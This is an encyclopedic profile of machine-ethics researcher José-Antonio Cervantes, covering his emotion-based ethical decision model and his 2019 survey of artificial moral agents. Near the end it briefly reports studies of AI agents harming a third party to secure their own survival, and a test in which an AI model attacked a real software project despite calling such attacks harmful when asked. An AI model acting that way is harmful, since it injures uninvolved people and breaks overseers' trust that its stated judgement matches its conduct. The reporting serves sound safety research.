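# José-Antonio Cervantes: Career and Work in Machine Ethics

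## Career, collaborators and field of research

José-Antonio Cervantes is a computer scientist at the Centro Universitario de los Valles, a regional campus of the Universidad de Guadalajara in the town of Ameca in western Mexico. He builds computational models of human cognition. Some of this work is in machine ethics, the study of how to give artificial agents mechanisms for behaving ethically. An artificial agent is a program or robot, such as a self-driving car, that perceives its surroundings and acts on them.

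He is the first author of a widely cited survey of artificial moral agents, which *Science and Engineering Ethics* published online in 2019 and in print in 2020. He and his co-authors define an artificial moral agent (AMA) as any software agent or robot capable of moral behaviour, or at least of avoiding immoral behaviour. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 overview of attempts to put ethics into computer systems, lists it among the field's earlier surveys. He has published at least eighteen papers, five of which deal with ethics.

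### Career

The published record begins with *A biologically inspired computational model of Moral Decision Making for autonomous agents* (Cervantes, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), from a July 2013 conference on cognitive informatics in New York. The paper gives their address as the Department of Computer Science at Cinvestav in Guadalajara. Cinvestav is a Mexican public institute for research and postgraduate teaching. The address does not show what position Cervantes held there, since a doctoral student and a professor would both list it.

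He had probably moved to Los Valles by October 2017. *Search for an Appropriate Behavior within the Emotional Regulation in Virtual Creatures* (Rosales, Ramos and colleagues, 2017) listed addresses at the Los Valles campus, Cinvestav and a university in Toluca. Cervantes was the last of its four authors, and he used the Los Valles address afterwards. The 2019 survey places him in the campus's Department of Computer Science and Engineering, as does *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents* (Cervantes, López and Cervantes, 2020), on which he was corresponding author. He was still there in August 2023, when *Social Robots and Brain–Computer Interface Video Games* (Cervantes, López and colleagues, 2023) reviewed new technology for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

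dblp, a free database of computer science publications, lists nine journal articles and seven conference papers by Cervantes up to 2023. He is first author of seven of the sixteen. The site CSAuthors lists seventeen publications because it runs to 2025. Both omit the ADHD review, which brings the total to at least eighteen. His identifier in ORCID, the international register of researchers, is 0000-0002-4228-2398.

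### Collaborators

Cervantes has written almost all his papers with regular collaborators. Félix Ramos of Cinvestav co-authored all seven papers that dblp lists up to 2017, but only the survey after that. Luis-Felipe Rodríguez, who was at the Instituto Tecnológico de Sonora in 2019, co-authored the three early ethics papers and the survey. Sonia López of the Universidad de Guadalajara is his most frequent co-author, with eleven of the sixteen papers.

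Salvador Cervantes, also of the Universidad de Guadalajara, first appears as José-Antonio's co-author in 2019. Francisco Cervantes, who was at ITESO, a Jesuit university in the Guadalajara area, that year, has co-authored three papers with José-Antonio. Their shared surname, which is not evidence that they are related, makes citations easy to confuse. "Cervantes et al. (2020)" can mean the survey, whose first author is José-Antonio, or the proposal for ethical cognitive architectures, whose first author is Salvador.

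Cervantes's research subjects changed when his collaborators did. He and Ramos modelled how a virtual creature makes decisions, plans and controls its emotions. He later worked with López and Salvador Cervantes on drones, brain signals and literature reviews. His work in both periods also dealt with ethics.

### Research outside ethics

Most of the early papers model one or two functions of a cognitive architecture, a general computational model of how perception, memory, emotion, planning and decision-making work together. Soar and ACT-R are long-established examples, and Cervantes and colleagues cited a count in 2020 of several hundred such architectures over forty years. Some aim at rational behaviour, like that of a chess robot, which is judged only by whether it makes the correct move. Others aim at human behaviour, so an agent may make mistakes, provided they are the ones a person would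 typically make in the same situation.

Cervantes's models are of the human-like kind. In 2015 Cervantes wrote two conference papers with Ramos and Yingxu Wang, one on human decision-making and one on motor planning in virtual creatures. In 2017 Cervantes, Jonathan-Hernando Rosales, López, Félix Ramos and Marco Ramos published a thirty-page article in *Cognitive Systems Research* on a model that integrates planning (working out a course of action towards a goal) and decision-making (choosing among the options). The model also takes into account affective information, meaning emotional associations. A memory of pain, for instance, can count against the shortest route.

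The other 2017 paper dealt with emotions that prompt the wrong behaviour. Rosales and colleagues started from the observation that people regulate their emotional behaviour partly by conscious effort, drawing on behaviours they learned earlier. An old behaviour rarely fits a new situation exactly, so a virtual creature has to adapt it. For this, they used a learning classifier system, a machine-learning technique that keeps a set of if-then rules, strengthens those that lead to reward and tries variations. In principle, a creature that has learned to attack when frightened could learn to back off when the threat is large.

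From 2019 Cervantes and López worked on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device with the brain's electrical activity. They presented such interfaces for flying drones as tools for cognitive training, and in 2020 they examined whether drones could serve as a serious game for people with ADHD. CogniDron-EEG, a cognitive training system that pairs a brain-computer interface with a drone, followed in 2023. EEG stands for electroencephalography, the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp.

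This sort of training uses neurofeedback, which Cervantes and colleagues explain in the ADHD review as it applies to video games. Players control the game through their EEG signal instead of a joystick or keyboard. They advance by reaching and holding a particular mental state, which software detects as a specific change in the signal. One common target is the balance between slow theta waves and faster beta waves. The hope is that practising attention in the game will help a child hold it elsewhere. The review lists as open questions whether the improvement carries over to daily life and whether such games might be addictive.

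Most of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from the same review, which covers papers published between January 2010 and June 2022 and draws on searches of four databases. Two authors screened the results independently, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 17 of 332 search results on social robots, which interact with a child as a companion or a therapist's helper, and 19 of 103 candidates on brain-computer games.

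| | Social robots | Brain-computer games |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the review | 17 | 19 |
| Papers reporting a study | 16 | 19 |
| Studies of effectiveness | 19% | 53% |
| Studies of feasibility | 56% | 32% |
| Studies of usability | 25% | 5% |
| Studies of anatomical changes in the brain | none | 11% |

The games are further along than the robots. Only three robot studies tested whether the robot helped clinically, compared with ten game studies, six of which had a control group. Half of the ten game studies involved more than fifty children with ADHD, while some of the robot trials had fewer than ten participants and ran for about four sessions. Cervantes and colleagues called the robots promising and their results preliminary, which seems right and perhaps a little generous. They found just two applications on the market that doctors prescribe to children with ADHD, Focus Pocus and EndeavorRx.

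In 2025 Cervantes returned to individual mental functions with a systematic review of biologically inspired models of visuospatial working memory, again published in *Cognitive Systems Research*. Visuospatial working memory briefly stores what things look like and where they are while a person uses the information. It lets someone glance at a crowded table, look away and still reach for the right glass. An agent with a human-like cognitive architecture needs something equivalent, or it would have to look again before every movement.

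A few of Cervantes's papers are unrelated to this work. He is the sixth of eight authors on a 2022 paper about purifying bioethanol and the fifth of nine on another. Both concern pressure swing adsorption, which passes a vapour through a material that traps one component at high pressure and releases it when the pressure drops. The researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the plant's behaviour, which engineers call identification. Two of his co-authors on both papers, Jesse Rumbo-Morales and Felipe Sorcia-Vázquez, have other bioethanol papers in CUVALLES, the campus's publication list, so this looks like a local collaboration in which he had a supporting role. He also had a minor part in a 2021 paper on a modified k-means algorithm, a method for sorting data into groups, and in a 2022 paper on scheduling jobs for a single machine.

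### The ideas behind the ethics papers

*Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics* distinguishes a narrow and a wide sense of machine ethics. The narrow sense covers which moral standards engineers should build into a machine and in what form. The wide sense also covers prior questions, such as whether anyone should build moral machines at all and which decisions people should keep for themselves. Cervantes works almost entirely in the narrow sense. In their 2020 proposal, Cervantes and colleagues acknowledged the dispute over whether creating ethical machines is right or wrong, but stated that they did not aim to contribute to it.

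They classify machines using the philosopher James Moor's 2006 division of ethical agents into four classes. Ethical impact agents do good or harm, whether intended or not, as a robot does when it takes over work that is dangerous to people's health. Implicit ethical agents cannot tell right from wrong, but their designers have built them to avoid doing wrong. A cash machine, for example, is designed to pay out the correct sum, though it has no concept of honesty. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information and reach a judgement, as a care robot would if it weighed a patient's refusal of treatment against the danger to the patient. Full ethical agents can do the same and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. On Moor's account, only human beings are full ethical agents.

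The term "artificial moral agent" is loose, and whether it covers the cash machine depends on the definition. In 2020 Cervantes and colleagues used it for explicit ethical agents, which excludes the cash machine. The definition in the 2019 survey also includes agents that merely avoid immoral behaviour, as a well-built cash machine arguably does.

*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* describes Moor's scheme as almost canonical, but sets a higher standard for an explicit agent, which must be able to justify what it does. The same article reports an objection from the philosopher Anthony Beavers, who finds the scheme anthropocentric because it ranks machines by their likeness to people. Beavers would call anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined" a moral agent, and reserve a separate term for agents that are also responsible.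 *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, a 2026 paper on moral advisers that combine several large language models, discusses a more recent proposal based on three properties: creativity beyond programmed responses, independent ethical judgement, and the ability to take part in moral discussion with others.

An explicit ethical agent needs some standard to judge by, and most designers have borrowed one from moral philosophy. Utilitarian ethics judges an act by its consequences for everyone it affects. Suppose a care robot brings heart tablets to an old man who refuses them, and the robot can either accept the refusal or phone his doctor. A utilitarian robot would work out the expected value of each act *a*:

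V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σᵢ uᵢ(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the robot does *a*, and uᵢ(o) is how good or bad that outcome is for person *i*. The robot picks the act with the highest total. In an invented example, serious illness counts as −100. If accepting the refusal carries a 10% risk of illness, its value is −10. If phoning the doctor cuts the risk to 1% but reduces the man's privacy, which counts as −5, phoning has a value of −6, so the robot phones. If the loss of privacy counts as −12 instead, phoning has a value of −13, so the robot accepts the refusal. The choice depends on the value given to privacy, which is hard to decide.

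Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it respects duties or rules. If a man refuses his tablets, a robot whose only rule is "respect a competent adult's refusal" leaves them on the table. A second rule, "do not let a patient come to serious harm", can conflict with the first. If the man will fall seriously ill without the tablets, each of the robot's options breaks one of its rules. This is the kind of moral dilemma that matters for Cervantes's work, and a list of rules cannot resolve it unless the designer also supplies a ranking or some other way to compare violations.

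Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished three strategies for building an ethical standard into a machine. A top-down design turns an ethical theory into a procedure, as with the formula and the rules above. Its designers can say in advance what the agent should do, but they must foresee the cases in which the theory gives a bad answer or none. In a bottom-up design, the agent learns from experience. The care robot, for example, might study several thousand refusals that nurses had handled and imitate their responses. It would cope better with variety, but it would also learn the nurses' habitual mistakes. A hybrid design combines the two. The makers could fix the rule about respecting refusals and let the robot learn from the nurses how dangerous a missed dose must be before it phones the doctor.

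## The ethical decision-making model of 2013–2016

Between 2013 and 2016, Cervantes and his co-authors published three versions of their model of ethical decision-making. The hybrid model combines ethical rules with values that the agent learns from experience. Its distinctive feature is its use of emotion. The agent attaches pleasant or unpleasant values to people, objects and the ethical rules themselves, and uses these values to help choose what to do when the rules conflict.

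### From the first paper to the 2016 model

In their July 2013 conference paper, Cervantes and colleagues objected that most computational models of decision-making considered only the agent's own goals and needs. These models disregarded other agents' needs, ethical values and social norms, which people do take into account. The first version of their model was meant to let an agent use ethical and moral judgement in its decisions. They ran simulations and concluded that the model made virtual agents more believable when facing moral dilemmas.

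Believability matters most for characters in games and training simulations, where a convincing thief is as useful as a convincing nurse. Making ethical decisions is a different aim, and much of what is questionable about the model comes from pursuing both aims at once.

Later that year, *Cognitive Process of Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents* (Cervantes, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) defined moral decision-making as choosing among alternatives on the basis of ethical, moral and religious principles, together with a person's feelings, emotions and beliefs about right and wrong. The article also proposed a function that weights each criterion according to the agent's mood and emotional state. Two identical robots in the same situation could therefore act differently if their moods differed.

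*Autonomous Agents and Ethical Decision-Making*, published in *Cognitive Computation* online in 2015 and in print in 2016, presents the most developed version of the model. This version divides the work among modules named after brain regions, and the paper tries it on three types of case.

### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a set of possible actions. A module named after the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, rates the pleasure or displeasure the agent associates with each person and object that each action would affect. For example, a care robot might have a strongly positive value for the woman it looks after, a weak one for her television and a negative one for a visitor who once kicked the robot.

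A second module, named after the medial prefrontal cortex, estimates reward and punishment from past experience. If the woman has usually thanked the robot for doing as she asked, the module assigns obedience a high expected reward.

A third, named after the anterior cingulate cortex, checks the action against the agent's ethical rules. Each rule has a level of agreement (how far the agent accepts it) and emotional information about keeping or breaking it. These do not always match, since people may fully accept that lying is wrong but feel almost nothing about a white lie, or feel terrible about breaking a rule they only half believe in.

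The orbitofrontal module then merges all these results into one value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose an armed thief breaks into the house and the old woman tells her care robot to hit him. The robot can obey, or it can refuse and sound the alarm. It has two rules, "do not hit people" and "defend the person in your care". Hitting breaks the first and refusing breaks the second, so this is a moral dilemma. The simplest way to merge the values is to add them:

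V(a) = A(a) + R(a) + Σᵣ gᵣ × eᵣ(a)

Here A(a) is the total pleasure or displeasure attached to the people and objects that action *a* affects, and R(a) is the expected reward minus the expected punishment. The term gᵣ is the level of agreement with rule *r*, from 0 to 1, and eᵣ(a) is the emotional value of the action's effect on the rule, positive if the action keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The formula and the numbers below are illustrative, not the authors' own.

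| | Hit the thief | Refuse and sound the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| People and objects affected | +2 | −3 |
| Past reward and punishment | +1 | +2 |
| "Do not hit people" (agreement 1.0) | broken: 1.0 × −4 = −4 | kept: 1.0 × 3 = +3 |
| "Defend the person in your care" (agreement 0.8) | kept: 0.8 × 5 = +4 | broken: 0.8 × −5 = −4 |
| Total | 3 | −2 |

The robot hits the thief. If breaking the first rule by hitting someone felt worse, at −10 instead of −4, the value of hitting would fall to −3 and the robot would sound the alarm instead. Nothing else would have to change, including how dangerous the thief is and how much the robot agrees with each rule.

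Mood can reverse the choice again. If fear doubles the weight of the first row of the table, a frightened robot scores hitting at −1 and the alarm at −5, so it hits the thief. Lashing out when frightened suits a game character but would be worrying in a care robot.

### The tests

The 2016 article describes tests of a virtual agent in hypothetical cases. In the first type of case, no option breaks a rule. For example, a care robot might have to decide whether to read aloud or make tea, and its choice would depend mostly on preference and past experience. In the second type, one option breaks a rule but brings a better reward, as when the robot could please the woman by taking a neighbour's newspaper. In the third type, every option breaks a rule, as in the case of the thief.

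The outcome in each case is the option that the agent picks. These cases are a sensible check on the decision-making mechanism because they cover situations where no rule applies, where rules conflict with a reward and where they conflict with each other. They are weak evidence of anything more. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, classes example scenarios as informal evaluation. They give a first indication of what a machine can do, but do not cover all the situations it might meet. The survey allows that this may be good enough when researchers are mainly building theory, as Cervantes and his co-authors were.

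To show that the agent decides as people do, researchers would have to give people the same cases and compare the answers. The claim about believability also needs human judges, since it concerns how the behaviour looks to an audience. Cervantes and his co-authors mention neither judges nor a comparison in the abstracts of the two 2013 papers.

Even a close match with human answers would not show that the choices were right. Tolmeijer et al. consider three standards a tester might use and find problems with each. Popular opinion varies between cultures and has been badly wrong, as it was about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions. The law does not cover most matters of everyday morality, including most lies.

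They add that the difficulty matters less in practice, because people largely agree about ordinary situations and hard dilemmas are rare. If so, the second type of case is the most useful test of this model. Almost everyone would say that the robot should leave the newspaper where it is, so a robot that takes it has plainly failed. The thief case is a worse test because reasonable people could defend either choice.

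### Emotion and right action

Changing the emotional value from −4 to −10 altered what the robot did, which shows that emotional information has an effect, but not that the robot with the more negative value made the better choice. A designer who picks −10 because robots ought not to hit people has already made the moral judgement, and the emotional value only stores that judgement. If the robot learns the value instead, it may learn a bad one.

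Cervantes and colleagues included emotion mainly because human moral decisions involve it and they wanted human-like agents. That is a good reason if the goal is a believable character but a poor one if the goal is good conduct, since a faithful copy of human judgement would include its mistakes. They noted in 2013 that moral judgement is a skill many people perform incorrectly.

The model is not based on a moral theory either. Tolmeijer et al. list the 2016 version among eight papers whose ethical theory is "ambiguous", a group that includes attempts to imitate the human brain. They stress that the label is not a criticism. Still, a utilitarian's number is wrong if it misstates someone's well-being, and it is harder to say what would make a feeling about a rule wrong.

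A better defence of emotion in agents is that it might make them behave better, whether or not it makes them more human. *Survival at Any Cost?* gives a recent version of this argument for agents built on large language models.

This 2025 paper tested such agents in simulated survival scenarios where an agent could help itself by harming a third party. Over 570 runs, some agents behaved ethically throughout, some were highly exploitative, and others changed their conduct with the pressure they were under. The paper proposes an Ethical Self-Regulation System that gives an agent a simplified model of emotions as an internal guide, on the grounds that purely logical reasoning may not be enough.

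The same researchers cite evidence that language-model agents are highly susceptible to emotional stimuli. If feelings can lead an agent to behave well, anyone who can manipulate its feelings can also make it behave badly. In the example of the thief, the old woman might get her robot to hit him just by frightening it.

### One value for everything

Merging every consideration into one value creates a separate problem, because praise can outweigh a rule that the robot fully accepts. In the earlier example, the calm robot feels −10 about hitting people and therefore refuses. But if the woman has praised it warmly for obeying her, the past-reward figure for hitting might be 3 instead of 1. Hitting then comes to −1, which beats the alternative's −2, so the robot hits the thief.

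Utilitarian designs have a similar weakness. Tolmeijer et al. point out that even when a designer can put a number on every consequence, adding the numbers up may be inappropriate. The designer could protect a rule by making the penalty for breaking it too large for the other terms to offset. But the rule would then be absolute, and smaller differences in feeling about it would no longer matter. Two rules protected this way could still conflict.

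Other designers rank their principles instead. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a system that Dennis and colleagues published in 2016, the year Cervantes's model appeared in print. The system puts ethical principles in a strict order and, when the available plans break different principles, picks the least unethical plan. To ensure that the system respects this order, the designers use model checking, which automatically and exhaustively tests it against a specification. If "do not hit people" were ranked first, no amount of praise would make the robot hit the thief.

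*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes a more flexible kind of ranking for agents that learn by reward. Such an agent uses default rules, which hold unless something defeats them, to work out its obligations from the morally relevant facts. The danger to the woman would oblige the robot to defend her, and the injury to the thief would oblige it to hold back. If it could not do both, it would follow the obligation with the higher priority. Expected praise counts as a moral reason only if a designer makes it one.

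Ranking also has a drawback. A robot with "do not hit people" at the top would stand by while the thief killed the woman, if hitting him were the only way to stop it. A merged value can reflect degree, so hitting a deadlier thief would score higher. Merging also gives an answer in every dilemma, apart from exact ties, without anyone having to rank the rules beforehand, which Tolmeijer et al. acknowledge is difficult. Cervantes et al.'s definition of moral decision-making suggests another reason for merging, because if principles, beliefs and feelings all contribute to a single choice, they have to be combined at some point.

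In the survey by Tolmeijer et al., six of the seven hybrid systems that combine theories in a fixed hierarchy give duties priority over consequences. That seems safer for a care robot, which could follow a few ranked rules about violence and consent and use something like Cervantes's merged value for all lower-priority considerations.

### The brain-region names

The module names reflect the project's underlying assumption that neuroscience and psychology can guide the design of intelligent systems. This is reasonable as a source of ideas, since brain research gave the authors grounds for treating feeling, experience and rules as separate contributions to a decision. But the names add no evidence that the model is correct, because renaming the modules "feelings", "experience" and "rules" would not change any number in the table.

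Plebe (2014), in *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions*, also started from evidence about the brain but divided the work differently. The model's orbitofrontal component, which also represents values, works with the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. A second component, named after the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, evaluates those values and compares them with negative ones stored in the amygdala. In Cervantes's model, the orbitofrontal module does the final merging itself, so the anatomy evidently did not determine either design, though both may be useful.

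There is also doubt about how far morality has its own place in the brain. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, argue that the "moral brain" is a troublesome idea because it could end up including the entire brain. Plebe likewise based his model on evidence that moral behaviour relies on circuits that people use for emotion and decision-making in general. This matters less for two of the three modules in the model by Cervantes and his co-authors, because they deal with pleasure, reward and punishment, which are part of any decision. It matters more for the module that checks ethical rules.

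Naming the modules after brain regions would mean more if the names led to predictions. For example, researchers could disable the medial prefrontal module and see whether the agent then made the same mistakes as patients with damage to that region. A match would be evidence that the module and the region have similar functions.

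## The 2019 survey of artificial moral agents

After building an ethical agent, Cervantes and his co-authors compared it with other people's. *Artificial Moral Agents: A Survey of the Current Status*, written with López, Rodríguez, Salvador Cervantes, Francisco Cervantes and Ramos, appeared online in November 2019. To assess the field's progress, they analysed models from the previous two decades and proposed a taxonomy for classifying them. The taxonomy is useful for a first classification, but several of its entries are wrong.

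### Definition and taxonomy

The survey's definition of an artificial moral agent also includes machines that merely avoid immoral behaviour. It does not require consciousness, free will or responsibility, so engineers can use it without settling what those are. But it does not specify what counts as avoiding immoral behaviour. For example, if a robot stands still while someone walks into a hole, it is unclear whether letting the harm happen counts as immoral.

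The taxonomy has three levels: Moor's classes of ethical agent, the three design strategies (top-down, bottom-up and hybrid), and a criterion for how the agent deals with ethical problems. The four criteria are non-malicious code, normative ethics, situationism and empirical. Non-malicious code is the least demanding and suits Moor's implicit agents. Normative ethics covers designs that follow a moral theory such as utilitarianism. Roughly speaking, situationism makes the right act depend on the circumstances of each case, and an empirical criterion draws on observation or experience.

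These four criteria are different kinds of things. Non-malicious code is a property of software, normative ethics is a family of theories, and "empirical" describes where a standard comes from. A robot that learned from experience that the right act varies with the circumstances would fit two of the criteria equally well.

Cervantes and his co-authors classified five of the eleven models as top-down, two as purely bottom-up and four, including their own, as hybrid. The purely bottom-up strategy is the closest to the way developers now train language models.

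### A speeding driver

GenEth, one of the systems in the survey, derives ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts. Its creators, Anderson and Anderson (2014), argue that autonomous systems should follow explicit principles determined by a consensus of ethicists.

In one of GenEth's driving cases, a driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car can take control or leave the driver alone. GenEth scores both actions on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. It then subtracts the scores for leaving the driver alone from the scores for taking control, which gives

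(0, 0, −2, 4, 0)

Taking control scores 2 lower on autonomy and 4 higher on the speed limit, with no difference on the other duties. The ethicist says taking control is the correct answer.

GenEth learns from such answers by inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that covers all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. Swapping the two actions turns a right example into a wrong one, here (0, 0, 2, −4, 0). A rule that fits both might be "take control if the speed-limit difference is at least 3 and the autonomy difference is no lower than −2". Many other rules would fit too, so this case doesn't determine what the car should do when a driver is only slightly over the limit, for instance at (0, 0, −2, 1, 0), and the ethicist has to supply more cases.

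Adding up the differences would also work here, because −2 + 4 is positive, but it can fail in other cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one from MedEthEx, an earlier system by the same researchers that advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. A man turns down an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm and +2 on respect for autonomy, for a total of 0. Trying again to persuade him scores −1 on autonomy and, if it is likely to save him, +2 on avoiding harm, for a total of +1. Weighting those two duties equally would therefore favor trying again. The ethicists say the health worker should accept the refusal, because the decision is fully the patient's own.

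Anderson and colleagues concluded that fixed weights were not expressive enough to capture how duties relate to each other. This challenges Cervantes's own model, which merges everything into one value. MedEthEx learns its rules instead, but it can learn a principle only where ethical experts agree on the answers, which rules out many of the hardest cases.

### A hole in the ground

The survey also covers a robot that predicts the results of its actions before it acts. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called its central component a consequence engine. The engine simulates each possible action and rates the danger to everyone nearby from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). They illustrated it with a robot and a human who are both heading towards a hole:

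| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |

If all of the robot's actions left the human equally safe, it would protect itself. Otherwise, it must take the action least dangerous for the human. Here, it therefore moves ahead and to the right, and the collision stops her from reaching the hole.

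The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. Every half second, a laptop simulated about thirty possible actions up to ten seconds ahead. When the ethical robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. In the next experiment, a second robot stood in for the human and drove straight toward the hole, which it could not detect. The ethical robot intercepted it in every run.

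The researchers then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. The ethical robot saved at least one of the two in 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reported that it saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14.

In the 14 failures, the ethical robot had time to save one robot but saved neither. Winfield reports that it sometimes "dithers", setting off towards one robot, then detecting the danger to the other and changing course too late to reach either. It succeeded in other runs largely by luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other.

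The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two robots to rescue, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on it. Almost any rule would have done better than none. A reader of the blog quoted an Asimov novel in which robots break such ties at random and then stick to their choice. That rule would probably have saved one robot in most of the 14 runs, though it would not show which one deserved rescue. This problem is easy to miss in written dilemmas, where nobody runs out of time to choose.

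### Errors in the entries

Cervantes and his co-authors credited MedEthEx, which dates from 2005, with a trial on 173 medical students. But that trial was published in 2000 and apparently tested a different program with almost the same name. Fleetwood, Vaught and colleagues (*MedEthEx Online*, 2000) had built a teaching program at a medical school in Philadelphia, in which students type questions to an on-screen patient, choose a course of action and receive feedback. The later MedEthEx works out which action is ethically preferable.

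Fleetwood and colleagues compared 89 students who took an ordinary ethics course with 84 who did two computer sessions in place of two group discussions. Both groups averaged 83 on the final exam. When the students met a person trained to play a patient, the computer group covered more of the ethical content (69% against 55%) but scored lower on patient satisfaction (79% against 87%). The study tested teaching, so it doesn't show whether the later program's advice was good. The evidence for that program was much more limited. Anderson and colleagues trained it on four of the 18 possible cases of a single type of dilemma and reported that the resulting principle covered the rest.

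Cervantes and his co-authors also wrongly labelled W.D., another program from the Andersons and Armen, as utilitarian. The program is named after the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Anderson and colleagues sided with Ross against utilitarianism, partly because a utilitarian calculation could permit killing one person to save five. The mistake may have arisen because two of Ross's seven duties, doing good and avoiding harm, derive from utilitarianism. The others include keeping promises and returning favours.

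The team built a utilitarian program named Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. It only does arithmetic, although the survey describes it as using machine learning. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is, at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. If an action is very likely to delight one person and somewhat likely to mildly annoy another, it scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × −1 = 1.1. Jeremy recommends the action with the highest score and does not learn from the result.

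The remaining slip concerns LIDA, a cognitive architecture that Wallach and others proposed adapting for moral decisions. The survey classifies it as a hybrid but assigns it a criterion that the taxonomy does not list for hybrids, so either the entry or the taxonomy needs correcting.

Most of these errors concern theory and evidence rather than design strategy, so the totals of five, two and four may well be correct. But the original paper on each system is a more reliable source for which theory it follows and how well its makers tested it.

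### What has changed since 2019

Cervantes and his co-authors concluded that researchers had tested their prototypes only in controlled settings. They also saw "a long way to go" before artificial moral agents could replace human judgement in difficult, surprising or ambiguous situations. Both conclusions were fair in 2019. In Winfield's experiment, for instance, the hole was virtual, and his team had to tell the robot where it was.

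The point about controlled settings is now outdated. ChatGPT appeared three years after the survey, and people now ask language models moral questions in daily life. With Jeremy, a user has to list everyone an action affects, and with MedEthEx, a user has to answer questions about the duties involved. A language model can start from an ordinary description of the situation, even if its developers never foresaw that situation.

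How well a language model judges moral situations depends on how researchers test it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard ethical scenarios, which point out the morally important facts, the models generally did better than the non-experts. When the researchers mixed those facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. This would be a problem for a care robot, which would have to notice for itself that an old woman's remark about her tablets matters more than her remark about the weather.

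*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) examined whether openly available models could help people think through moral problems. The models' performance varied widely, and they were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the principle that best explains the facts of a case. Developers have released much stronger models since both studies, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk.

Even good judgement would not guarantee good conduct. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes replays of a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The institute reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks rarer, though the model often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Winfield's robot could hardly show this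 gap between judgement and conduct, because the same calculation rates its actions and selects them. Researchers have to test what a language model does as well as what it recommends.

So the second conclusion still holds, but for a somewhat different reason. In 2019, few systems could process an unfamiliar moral problem. Language models can, but it is unclear whether they notice what matters and act on it.

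### Where language models fit

The taxonomy has no obvious place for a trained language model. Its writing suggests that it is one of Moor's explicit agents, since it can identify the ethical considerations in a case and reach a verdict. But Moor's class concerns how an agent processes ethical information, and a model's account of its reasoning may not describe that process accurately.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested a range of models on more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means sacrificing others. The models leaned towards duties in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but shifted towards consequences in the explanations they gave afterwards. Someone applying the "normative ethics" criterion could therefore label the same model differently depending on which text they read.

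Language models are easier to classify by design strategy. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is bottom-up. Developers then train it further, often with written principles as well as people's ratings of its answers, and the principles add a top-down element. "Hybrid" is probably the right label, but it also covers Cervantes's 2016 model, whose rules and emotional values a designer can inspect and change one at a time. Nobody can do that with a language model's ethics, which are spread across billions of numbers.

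*Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues more broadly that older criteria for artificial moral agents assumed people could see how a system worked. It proposes ten replacements focused on how a system functions, including sensitivity to context, resilience and openness to correction. These would help a hospital decide whether to use a particular model, which the 2019 taxonomy was never meant to do. The taxonomy could still cover language models if it recorded the source of an agent's ethical standard separately from whether anyone can inspect that standard.

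### Reception

In 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted about 120 citations of the survey. The count doesn't show how many of those papers use the taxonomy, but two reviews from 2025 suggest that later work has used the survey's definition and conclusion more than its taxonomy.

Reiter, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, begin their account by quoting the definition, but add conditions that Cervantes and his co-authors did not impose. A moral agent must be accountable for what it does and able to interact with its surroundings, act without human intervention and adapt to varied situations. These conditions would exclude many machines that meet the quoted definition, including most implicit agents. The shared definition therefore hides a disagreement about what a moral agent is.

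Reiter and colleagues also list the survey among the seven papers, out of ten, that take no side on whether anyone should build such agents. They cite its conclusion in the present tense, as evidence that AI has a long way to go before it can replace human judgement in complex situations. That may be true, but a review of prototypes from before 2020 can't establish it for the language models they mention in their introduction.

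*Computational Machine Ethics* cites the survey as one of four that inspired it, but sorts the field with a new taxonomy built around five continuing questions in machine ethics.

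## The 2020 proposal for ethical cognitive architectures

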